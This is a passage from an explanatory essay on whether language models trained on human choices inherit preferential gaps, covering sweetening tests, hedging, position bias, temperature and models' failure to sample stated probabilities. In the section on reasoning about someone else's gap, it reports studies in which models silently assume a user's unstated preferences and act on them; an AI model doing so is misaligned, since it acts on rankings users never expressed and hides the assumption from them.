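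Centaur's probabilities also track human hesitation to some extent. Binz and colleagues tested how well entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers, predicted nearly four million response times. Statistical models using Centaur's entropy accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for those using Llama's. These figures include variation explained by differences between groups in the data, which the statistical models adjust for separately, so entropy alone explains less. People can also respond slowly for reasons other than a preferential gap.

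None of this tests for gaps directly. Neither of the two simulations was a sweetening test, and in the sample tasks that Binz and colleagues print, such as choosing between two lotteries or spotting the odd one out of three objects, participants had to press one of the listed keys and could not defer.

### Does Centaur respond to the task or to past choices?

Critics have questioned whether Centaur's good predictions mean that it responds to the options as people do. People's successive choices are often related, for example because someone keeps pressing the same key, and a model can use this pattern to predict choices without using any information about what the keys stand for. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when the prompt contained no description of the task. In other tasks, it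 did worse than those models without the record of past choices.

An ideal imitator would use past choices along with everything else that helps, so using them is not a fault in itself. But if a model gives little weight to the options, adding a dollar to the egg in the sweetening test will hardly change its probabilities. The model may then seem to have a gap until the researcher has it choose between the egg with the dollar and the egg without it.

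A later study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), sets out a more precise way to test the criticism. It divides the prompt into the instructions, the options shown in each round, the feedback after each choice, and the choices themselves, so that researchers can change each part separately. It also distinguishes two versions of the criticism. In the stronger version, past choices contain everything useful for predicting the next one, so a model could ignore the rest of the prompt and predict just as well. In the weaker version, the model uses the layout of the text to work out where a choice comes next, but ignores what the text says about the options. Someone testing for preferential gaps in a model trained to imitate human choices would need to rule out both.

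Predicting the next choice from a human record is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, in which participants must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a model designed for the task. When it played by itself, it was less accurate than people and made many more perseveration errors, in which it kept using a rule that had stopped working. An imitator with this tendency might repeat its first answer throughout a sweetening test. Starting a new conversation for each question would prevent this.

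Two other critiques are more general. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nobody has tested Centaur severely and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it, and that the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people.

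The second argument matters less if inheriting a gap means reproducing human choice frequencies, because a model could do that by copying behaviour without the thinking behind it. The argument is more serious if inheriting a gap means having a stable gap that persists when the wording or circumstances change, because a model that has learned only surface regularities may stop showing the gap when a question looks unfamiliar.

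### What a sweetening test of an imitator would need

A literature search found no study that runs the sweetening test on a model fine-tuned on human choices, although one may exist. The models that Dickerson and colleagues trained would be good candidates. A researcher could have a model choose between a 45-year-old with two children who has three drinks a day and a childless 28-year-old who has one, then repeat the choice with the first patient sweetened to two drinks a day.

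The models trained on forced choices would suit this test better than those trained on choices where people could flip a coin. In the kidney studies, most people who could flip a coin did so when two patients differed only by one drink, while people without that option chose the lighter drinker. A model that imitated the first group well would therefore flip the coin on the third comparison, where the test requires a clear preference.

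The training data would contain few direct examples of that comparison. McElfresh and colleagues generated their patients at random, with ages from 25 to 70, up to two dependents and one to five drinks a day. The chance that two such patients have the same age and number of dependents and differ by exactly one drink is 1/46 × 1/3 × 8/25, or about 0.23%, which is roughly nine of the 3,960 training examples. A model would have to infer from other cases that people reliably favour the lighter drinker in such pairs, and separately infer how little one drink matters when the patients differ in other ways.

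A model that matches people's overall choice rates may still respond differently from people to a small improvement. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) illustrates this with twelve models that had no fine-tuning on human choices, including the more recent GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When a shopping question emphasises pleasure rather than usefulness, people choose the premium product more often, and they give less weight to price and more to quality. The models generally chose the premium product more often too, but the weights they gave to price and quality often did not shift as people's do. The sweetening test depends on this kind of weight because it measures how much an extra dollar changes a choice.

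The order of the options is another possible source of error. Buchanan and Foster showed models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, meaning that position decided the answer. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons where one investment was plainly better, in 14% of those where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of those between investments that their preference model valued equally.

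A model that chooses by the order of the options only in close calls can pass the sweetening test without having a preferential gap. To detect this, a researcher would have to ask every question in both orders and look at the two sets of answers separately. If the model nearly always picks whichever of the egg and the album comes first, the even split between them comes from position. A model that has copied human indecision should still vary its answers when the order stays the same.

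## Deferring, hedging and asking as signs of a gap

People who cannot rank two options often write "it depends", ask a question, or say the two are too different to compare. Ordinary text contains many such remarks but few records of someone facing the same pair of options repeatedly. An AI trained to imitate this text may therefore learn more about how people express indecision than about how they choose. People also make these remarks for reasons unrelated to preferential gaps.

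### Why people put off a choice

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir argued in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people put off choosing more often when they have good reasons to choose different options. In the experiments described in *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993), students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop offered only a popular Sony for $99, 34% said they would wait and learn more. When it also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 46% said they would wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa for $105, only 24% did.

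Someone who always takes the option with the highest value should not behave like this. If buying the Sony is better than waiting, it is still better when an Aiwa is also on offer. Another experiment ruled out the possibility that the second bargain had simply led students to expect good offers at other shops. Students first looked through all 12 gambles or apartments that could come up. They then saw two and could pick one or, at some cost or risk, ask for another. They asked for another 64% of the time when each option was better in one respect, and 40% when one was clearly better overall.

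People do defer, but conflict between options may not reliably make them do so. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications, with 26,703 people in total, that cast doubt on the earlier findings. If deferrals don't cluster where options conflict, a model that imitated people accurately would learn only a weak link between conflict and deferral.

People could also defer under conflict for reasons other than a lasting gap. Dhar (1997) found that people deferred more when the options were similarly attractive, but that this effect shrank after they practised trading the options off against money. Some of them had probably not yet worked out what they preferred. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a model by the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia in which people defer if they have not chosen by a certain time. In such a model, someone with a complete ranking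 could defer because the options were close and the comparison was slow.

### What an imitator learns from "it depends"

Suppose someone asks a woman whether she would rather have the Fabergé egg or her lost wedding album, and she answers "it depends". She may have a preferential gap, but she may also be indifferent or missing a fact, such as whether her sister has copies of the photographs. Or she may have a clear preference but a habit of not stating it, as a teacher might when pupils ask about politics. Further training can give a chatbot the same habit.

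An ideal imitator says "it depends" as often as people do, whatever their reasons. The words that follow are better evidence of those reasons. Someone who lacks a fact may continue with "on whether there are copies", while someone who is indifferent may add that either option would be fine. A model that predicts these continuations well must distinguish the reasons to some extent, but only as guesses about the writer. If half of the hedging writers lacked facts and half had preferential gaps, the model would ask about copies in about half of its hedging runs and call the options incomparable in the rest. Neither explanation would be good evidence about the model itself.

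A model's hedges may also not match its choices, because it may learn to answer open questions from one kind of text, such as advice columns, and to make forced choices from another, such as shopping records. If a model says "it depends" but takes the album whenever the user insists on an answer, it has copied people's hedging without their preferential gap.

A model can also ask a clarifying question without using the reply. Human advisers often ask questions before making a recommendation, and a model trained to imitate them can learn this sequence without learning to use what it is told. A researcher can test for this by giving the model each possible reply in turn and checking whether its recommendation changes.

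People also sometimes ask for facts they hardly need. In another experiment that Shafir and colleagues describe, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those who did not yet know their result, 61% would pay $5 to postpone the decision until they did. In separate groups that knew the result, 54% of those who had passed and 57% of those who had failed would buy the holiday at once, and only about 30% would pay to wait. Shafir and colleagues conclude that many students would have paid for information that would not affect their decision. These students wanted a definite reason for going, either as a reward for passing or as a consolation for failing.

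### Telling the causes apart

Three tests help to separate the four causes. The table shows the expected results for each cause, assuming that the woman who lacks facts would have a clear preference once she knew them.

| Cause of "it depends" | Someone adds a dollar to the egg | Someone supplies all relevant facts | Repeated forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential gap | Still hedges | Still hedges | Vary, with or without the dollar |
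| Missing facts | Usually still hedges | Picks one | Vary or follow a best guess |
| Indifference | Picks the egg and the dollar | Still hedges | Vary, but favour the egg once it comes with the dollar |
| Habit of neutrality | Still hedges | Still hedges | Favour the same option nearly every time |

Adding the dollar distinguishes indifference from the other causes. A researcher should also ask the model to choose between the egg plus the dollar and the egg alone, because a model that hedges even there is probably hedging out of habit. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. Qwen-3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, or say "Indifferent". Its reasoning repeatedly mentioned that an AI has no personal preferences and leaned towards "Indifferent", but its final answer was $30.

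When the choice was between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, the same model kept returning in its reasoning to the interest rate, which the question did not give, and answered "Indifferent". The missing fact led to that answer, so the word a model uses is weak evidence of why it did not pick an option.

If a hedge comes from ignorance, supplying the missing facts should end it. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses a well-known example to argue that some hedges would remain. A student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare without him. A few philosophers think instead that such choices are hard only because the chooser is ignorant of something.

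When testing a model, a researcher can put the relevant facts in the prompt. This works best for small invented choices, because nobody can supply every fact about a career. If the model responds with a question, the researcher can answer it and see whether the model still hedges. If it follows every answer with another question, missing facts are probably not the reason.

The third test can mislead, because people without a preference may still choose predictably. The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to fill in a missing amount so that two gift packages, each made up of cash and coupons, were equally attractive. A week later they had to choose between the packages, and 88% took the one with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons. Shafir and colleagues explain that people could easily justify this choice.

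A model that always picks the album may be indifferent and following a learned rule for breaking ties. A researcher can test this by adding a dollar to the egg, which should make an indifferent model switch. A model that still picks the album may rank it higher, or it may have a preferential gap between the two and a fixed rule for choosing in such cases. On the behavioural definition, both kinds of model prefer the album, however often they hedge.

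### Neutral answers from 24 models

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how often 24 language models avoid ranking values when they are free to do so. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from principles published by AI developers. In one part, the models compared pairs of values in the abstract. In the other, they chose between two actions in detailed moral dilemmas, and the researchers inferred from these choices which values the models had favored. Each part had a version with only two answers and a version that also allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

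When the models compared two values in the abstract and could give a neutral answer instead of ranking the two, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B, for example, mostly answered "Depends".

The dilemmas are a rough version of the full-information test. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy may well depend on the situation, and a dilemma describes one. Given a situation, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly picked an action, which suggests that missing facts explained many of their neutral answers. Versions of Mistral-3-8B stayed neutral in nearly all of the dilemmas, which fits a gap or a habit better than missing facts. Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" in about 70% of them. All these models learned from large amounts of human text, so later training probably explains much of the large differences between families.

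Removing the neutral answers produces a ranking whether or not the model had one. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and a model that would answer "Depends" to all 120 has to pick a winner in each when it has only two options. Sorting the values by number of wins then gives a ranking that looks no different from one produced by a model with firm views. Mahajan and colleagues also used deterministic decoding, which gives the same answer every time, so an answer to which the model assigned 51% probability counted as much as one to which it assigned 99%.

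Their results suggest that many of these forced answers revealed little about the model's values. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between its ranking of abstract values and the ranking inferred from its forced choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. When the model could be neutral about the abstract values, and only its decisive answers counted, the correlation rose to about 0.7. If the model had given neutral answers regardless of which values it was comparing, leaving out those pairs should not have raised the correlation. The model was apparently neutral where its forced answers were least informative. Gaps, near-ties or missing facts could explain this, and Mahajan and colleagues did not sweeten any option to find out which.

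When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they gave too few decisive answers to build a stable ranking.

Tak and colleagues score indecision as a failure of rationality, counting answers such as "undecidable" or "incomparable" as violations of completeness. They test completeness by asking each question twice, with the options in a different order, and counting how often the model picks the same option both times. A model that had copied a human gap and picked at random inside it would contradict itself about half the time and score badly. One that said "Indifferent" both times would presumably pass, so the test favours models that describe a gap as indifference. Tak and colleagues found that models scored higher across their rationality tests when they reasoned before answering. A higher completeness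 score could mean that reasoning settled the hard comparisons, or only that the models applied the same arbitrary rule each time.

### Reasoning about someone else's gap

An assistant that acts for an undecided user also has to notice when the user's stated preferences don't settle a choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-weight model OSS-120B. The prompts described someone's preferences, and some of the questions could not be answered from the description.

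For example, suppose a person ranks four items from A, the best, to D, the worst. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers A and D together to B and C together, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst. All four models nearly always answered such questions by assuming that she prefers the bundle with the best item. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20, and they seldom mentioned the assumption. When the models could write and run code, they built the same assumption into the program and got every one of these questions wrong.

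In another task, the models saw a list of comparisons and had to say whether one item was preferred to another. Two items can be ranked only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Claude and Gemini often ranked items that no chain connected, sometimes by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and declare items incomparable when a chain did connect them. So a model may also say "incomparable" because it has missed a chain.

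Adding the answer option "there is not enough information to decide" made Gemini better at recognising the open questions in this task, but Claude began to choose it even when the list gave enough information to decide. Worked examples and instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably fix the problem either.

These experiments test how models reason about gaps in a description, not whether the models have gaps of their own. A model could split evenly between the egg and the album in every sweetening test and still invent a ranking for someone else. The person in the prompt may not have a gap either, since she may just not have said how she ranks the bundles. But the errors matter in practice, because an assistant that fills in missing preferences without saying so would act on a ranking its user never expressed.

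### Training models to ask

Developers can train a model to ask more questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when and how to ask for clarification, rewarding it directly for asking. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains models that can either reason about an answer or ask a clarifying question. Its method is close to imitation, since the model learns from recorded conversations, each weighted in proportion to its reward.

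A small calculation shows what such weighting does. Suppose the recorded conversations contain a question in a share p of cases and a direct answer in the rest, and that the average rewards are r(ask) and r(answer), both positive. The weighted loss is then lowest when the model asks with probability

q = p × r(ask) / (p × r(ask) + (1 − p) × r(answer)).

If people in the training data ask a question instead of answering 30% of the time, and questions get an average reward of 0.9 while direct answers get 0.3, the model learns to ask 56% of the time. With the same training text but the rewards swapped, it learns to ask 12.5% of the time. How often a model asks after such training is therefore better evidence of the rewards than of how undecided the people in the data were.

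Training can also change the kind of questions an assistant asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used human participants to compare an assistant before and after it was trained to clarify people's requests. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people's replies contained less hedging and speculation. The results came closer to the intended target, and the assistant used 1,420 fewer tokens per round, mainly because it reasoned less before speaking.

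These experiments deliberately reward useful questions, so they don't show whether ordinary preference optimisation makes models ask fewer questions. It might, if people comparing single replies prefer complete answers over questions, but this is conjecture.

Training a model to ask good clarifying questions could make its remaining hedges more informative. If it reliably asks for every fact that would change its recommendation and still says "it depends" after getting the answers, missing facts are unlikely to be the cause.

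### Handing hard choices to people

Ruth Chang, who holds that options in hard choices are "on a par", wants machines to recognise such choices and pass them to people. She argues that current AI treats one option as better than, worse than or as good as another, and proposes deferring to a human as a fourth possibility, according to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes this kind of deferral from handling uncertainty. She argues that a machine may flip a coin when it is uncertain or when the options cannot be compared at all, but that in a hard choice the relation between the options never justifies a coin flip.

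Chang wants a person involved because, in her view, people settle hard choices by committing themselves. In the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang*, she gives the example of choosing between law and philosophy. Committing to philosophy gives someone a new reason to be a philosopher. Chang compares a machine that makes the choice for someone to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. The career may be good, but the child has not made it her own.

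According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang accepts that a machine can predict how a person would commit. But she argues that acting on the prediction makes the machine's values diverge from the person's unless the person actually commits. On this view, even a machine that imitates people perfectly should stop before the final choice.

Wang agrees that AI systems should take hard choices seriously but objects that Chang's argument does not specify which systems it covers, since an advanced language model can readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang also finds no reason in the argument why machines must recognise hard choices, given that people have long let simpler algorithms without this ability make decisions. Wang adds that stopping for human input would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous,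 and that a coin flip is acceptable for a minor hard choice, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Finally, because Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, Wang considers her definition a poor standard for machines that do not respond to reasons.

The objection about cars limits where Chang's proposal applies, but doesn't rule it out for slow and important decisions, such as career choices, where an adviser can wait for an answer.

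Wang accepts that a model trained on enough good data could in principle predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that anyone could collect the data. Records of choices rarely distinguish a preferential gap from indifference or uncertainty, and most people don't understand what a gap is well enough to label their own cases. Experts could label cases instead, but a small group of them would not represent everyone else.

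Ordinary people seem able to tell indifference from indecision without any training in philosophy. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants almost never answered "don't know" when two gambles were identical. The sweetening test doesn't require people to understand the concept of a preferential gap, because they only have to answer three plain questions. The test would still not distinguish a gap from missing facts, so researchers would also need to ask people what else they wanted to know.

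Imitation could therefore supply part of what Chang asks for. With suitable data, a model could learn to predict that most people would find a choice hard. It would still have to find out whether a particular user finds it hard, because a choice that divides or troubles most people may be easy for her. It would also need further training or a separate rule to make it stop before choosing, because people who write that they cannot decide often go on to say what they chose, and a model that imitates them will do the same.

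Wang sketches a system designed to stop at hard choices. It would apply the unanimity rule to several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently, and report a hard choice when they disagree. Wang has not built the system, and someone would still have to decide which weights to include. It would miss choices that people find hard if the range of weights were too narrow, and send them choices they find easy if it were too wide.

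## How the choice of output turns near-ties into rankings

A system that neither stops nor asks when two options are nearly tied has to output one of them. The rule that turns its probabilities into an answer can then hide a preferential gap, even if imitation training copied the gap perfectly.

### What temperature does to a near-tie

Suppose people take the album over the egg 52% of the time, and a model has learned exactly that probability. Before drawing an answer, the program raises each option's probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

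q(X) = p(X)^(1/T) / (p(album)^(1/T) + p(egg)^(1/T)).

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the program squares both probabilities, giving 0.2704 and 0.2304, so the album's share rises to 54%. At 0.1, it raises them to the tenth power, and the album's share rises to 69%. Greedy decoding picks the album every time.

| Temperature | Learned split 52/48 | Learned split 60/40 | Learned split 90/10 |
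|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52/48 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| 0.5 | 54/46 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| 0.1 | 69/31 | 98/2 | almost 100/0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Greedy decoding keeps only the order of the probabilities. If the model also gives the album 51% against the egg with a dollar, and gives the egg with the dollar 95% against the plain egg, its choices show a preferential gap when sampled at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, the same model always takes the album over either egg and the egg with the dollar over the plain egg, just as someone would who ranked the album first, the egg with the dollar second and the plain egg last.

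Greedy decoding can even pick the minority's choice, because it selects the most probable token at each step rather than the most probable whole answer. Suppose the album's 52% is split between answers that begin "Album" (27%) and "The album" (25%), while every answer for the egg begins "Egg" (48%). The most probable first token is then "Egg", so the model always names the egg, although most people chose the album.

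### Whether the fixed answers form a ranking

A model that uses greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same question, but its answers may still not form a consistent ranking. Suppose people split almost evenly on every pair of three options, and small accidents of training determine which option the model favors in each pair, independently of the other pairs. The three comparisons then have eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles, in which the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, or the reverse, so the model has a one in four chance of producing a cycle.

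Longer lists make a consistent ranking unlikely. Five options form ten pairs, which can come out in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, but only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of these are consistent rankings. With ten options, the chance of a consistent ranking is about one in ten million.

The sweetening test can also produce a cycle. Suppose the model reliably takes the egg with the dollar over the plain egg, and accidents decide its two comparisons with the album. There is then a one-in-four chance that it takes the plain egg over the album but the album over the egg with the dollar. Such a model would swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the plain egg, and so lose the dollar. It would do this in every run, whereas a model that samples evenly would do it in a quarter of its runs.

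Language models sometimes choose in cycles. In one example from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

But such cycles seem to be much rarer than they would be if models settled each near-tie independently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three states formed a cycle. If the models settled near-ties independently, a quarter of the groups with at least two unranked pairs would form cycles. To keep cycles below 1%, groups with that many unranked pairs could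 then make up no more than about 4% of the total.

Buchanan and Foster also found few cycles in choices between investments. In groups of three investments where the first two comparisons implied the result of the third, the third would agree half the time if each result were random and independent. It agreed 86% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 95% of the time for the other eleven models, although many of these comparisons had a clear winner.

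Mazeika and colleagues mention that models might have preferential gaps, but their prompts allowed only A or B. Larger models answered more decisively, which they interpret as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, though they note that decisive answers could be arranged at random. The low rate of cycles makes that unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a ranking that comes from a single arbitrary tendency.

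For example, suppose a model is slightly biased toward certain words, and the bias for each word is the same in every comparison. If this bias decides all the near-ties, greedy decoding ranks the options by how strongly the model is biased toward their names. This ranking has no cycles, but it may not reflect anything people care about. A very small bias is enough. Multiplying the odds of the album by 1.083 turns an even split into 52/48, and greedy decoding then always chooses the album.

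A shared rule can have the same effect. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, models applied the best-item rule to unranked bundles, and kept applying it when the researchers rewrote the description from symbols into ordinary language. Applying this rule to every pair gives a consistent ranking that the person in the description never stated.

### When the order of the options decides

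The order in which a prompt lists the options can also settle a near-tie. In Buchanan and Foster's estimates for Qwen 3 14B, coming first in the list added about 1.38 to an investment's logit, and each percentage point of expected return added about 0.63. Coming first was therefore worth a little over two percentage points of return. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was worth between four and five. If two investments were otherwise tied, a smaller improvement to the one listed second might not change the model's answer.

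Having the models reason before answering did not remove the position effect. Buchanan and Foster tested four models this way. The advantage of the first position grew in three of them, and in the fourth, Qwen 3 8B, the advantage shifted to the second position.

Newer models differ widely in how much the order of the options affects their answers. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four of them which of two attributes a future update should improve. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B gave nearly the same answers in both orders. Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their answer when the order was reversed on nearly half of the pairs that otherwise had a clear winner.

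Such reversals are some evidence of indecision. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a study of 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, in which reordering changed models' answers more often when their outputs were more uncertain. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses language models as judges, treats a reversed verdict as a sign that the judge cannot resolve the comparison. It reports these cases separately because averaging the two orders would hide them.

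Averaging is nevertheless common. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, present each pair in both orders and pool the answers. An even split in the pooled answers can hide a position bias. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this problem in a small test on matters of taste, such as the name of a café. A Claude Opus model's pooled answers were close to even, but the researchers could not tell whether it was indifferent or consistently chose the same position. In their main experiment, translating 18 dilemmas into English moved eight models' choice probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average, so the language of a question can also decide a near-tie.

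The order in which options are listed can by itself produce a consistent ranking. If a program always lists options alphabetically, a model that picks the first option in every near-tie will rank them alphabetically. Shuffling the lists would reveal this.

### Models that cannot carry out a mixture

Sampling at a temperature of 1 should preserve the split a model has learned. But many chatbots still give the same answer nearly every time, because their probabilities are already lopsided before sampling.

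Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight language models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 times. When the stated probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. They switched to "1" when it was just above 50%. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2, the maximum its developer allows, made almost no difference.

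The temperature setting cannot have caused this, though the result looks like greedy decoding. With a true 51/49 split, a program would need a temperature below 0.01 to produce the likelier answer 99% of the time. Given the instruction, the models themselves evidently assigned one answer a probability near 1.

In another task, a model had to assign a fragment of genetic material to gene A or gene B, after 1,000 fragments had matched A and 1,500 had matched B. All five models tested correctly calculated that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then chose B nearly every time.

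When Yang and Zhang instead requested an even split between two words, the models' biases toward particular words and positions had more influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, averaged over both orders, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "moon". When they lowered the requested share of Gemini's favoured word to 49%, Gemini chose the other word every time. A bias that decides exact ties may therefore have no effect once the prompt gives the model any reason to choose.

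Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) examined the logits behind such answers in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. The logits of GPT-4o's two leading answers sometimes differed by more than 14, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. By the temperature rule, turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. At the maximum permitted temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

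Much higher temperatures cause other problems. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found in 14 models that raising the temperature moves much of the probability to invalid continuations instead of neglected valid ones. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tried temperatures up to 10 and still did not get even samples, and the models increasingly failed to answer in the required format.

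Newer models also have difficulty choosing at random with specified probabilities. Gu and colleagues told several Gemini 3 models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. The models inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who targeted it would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choice were even. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 random processes and counted how often 100 samples were statistically compatible with the right distribution. A perfect sampler would score 100%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.18%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.7%, and no model exceeded 40%.

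Models trained only to imitate ordinary text spread their probability more evenly. Asked for a random digit, the finished version of Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while the version before further training put no more than 14% on any. Jang and colleagues found a change in the same direction in three model families. One of them, Mistral, had been fine-tuned on example answers without reinforcement learning, so imitating a narrower set of examples may be enough to concentrate a model's probabilities. Training on preference data can concentrate them further.

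These experiments test whether a model can follow an instruction to randomise. A model doesn't need that ability to copy a gap, because ordinary sampling will reproduce a 52/48 split it has learned. Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is closer to the question of inheritance. They had GPT-4o answer opinion questions in the role of people described by six facts, such as age, education and party. In 57% of the combinations of person and question they repeated, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. A real person might also answer consistently, but each description fits many people with different opinions.

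Jang and colleagues also varied the wording and the order of the answers between calls, which brought the overall results 21% closer to the human survey. This can improve a survey estimate, but the added variation comes from the prompts, so it is not evidence that the model was undecided.

### Random and fixed decisions in the same model

Whether a model answers randomly may depend on the task. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told models how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked them to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. The researchers then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate, showed the model the result, and repeated the process many times.

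A model that scales up the observed share will eventually reach ten heads or ten tails and then repeat that result forever, and which of the two it reaches depends on where it started. GPT-4o mini behaved this way at a temperature of 1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same spread of answers from every starting point. Cui and Yu therefore classified GPT-4o mini's decisions as deterministic and the other two models' as random. In a second task, predicting how long a man of a given age would live, they classified all the models' decisions as random.

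The test is better at detecting fixed answers than at confirming random ones. In the second task, the program drew a new age at random each time, but a model that always predicted 80 would also reach the same result from every starting point. Repeating an identical question is a more direct check, and the model should reason anew each time. Gu and colleagues point out that a model may settle on an answer while it reasons, so the probability it gives its final answer can be close to one in every run even if different runs reach different answers.

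### Training models to sample what they state

Training can partly close the gap between the mixture a model describes and the answers it gives. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that gave heads a probability of 67.8% when told a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time.

Their method uses reinforcement learning on groups of 64 answers to the same prompt. A single answer cannot be right or wrong here, so the reward depends on how common that answer was among the other 63:

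reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers).

Suppose the target is 52% album and 48% egg, but 60 of the 64 answers name the album. Each album answer gets a reward of 2 × (0.52 − 59/63) = −0.83, and each egg answer gets 2 × (0.48 − 3/63) = +0.86, so training makes the egg more likely. If all 64 answers got the same reward, the model would learn nothing, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average from every reward.

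After training, the model gave heads a probability of 4.1% on the biased coin, which is still eight times the correct value. Arabi and colleagues measured error as the distance between the sampled and target distributions, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance.

| Test | Share of the error that training removed |
|---|---|
| Most kinds of distribution used in training | 79% |
| The same kinds with new settings | 67% |
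| Kinds of distribution absent from training | 36% |

In the last row, the best possible temperature for each target removed only 19%. Training the model directly to match the target probabilities also worked well, but it lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 23 percentage points. The reward method left that score roughly unchanged.

A separate round of training on survey answers from different countries and draws from urns of coloured balls removed between 56% and 69% of the error on questions that described the situation without stating any probabilities. This is the result that matters most for preferential gaps, since a question about an egg and an album rarely comes with a target split. However, the method needs a known target during training. To restore a human gap, a developer would need choice frequencies for both the original and the sweetened pair, because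 a model trained to split evenly on everything would also split evenly between the two eggs.

### Whether a fixed answer reveals a preference

A model that always names the album need not prefer it, since an agent with a preferential gap may also follow a fixed rule when it has to pick something. People's forced choices have the same limitation. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 participants select several goods from each menu. Most of those whose choices he could analyse as utility maximisation were indifferent between at least some different goods. If they had been allowed only one item per menu, each of those ties would have looked like a choice of one good over another.

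The reply is right that a fixed answer is weak evidence of a ranking. But a model that always takes the album still fails to copy people who take it 52% of the time, and under the behavioural definition it also prefers the album. If the model takes whichever option comes first, whether it has a preference under that definition depends on whether always choosing an option means choosing it in both orders.

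The sweetening test can show more when a researcher presents each pair of options in both orders. In the table, every model reliably chooses the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, whichever comes first.

| What settles the choice | Egg against album | Egg and a dollar against album |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with ties going to the first option | First option | Egg and a dollar in both orders |
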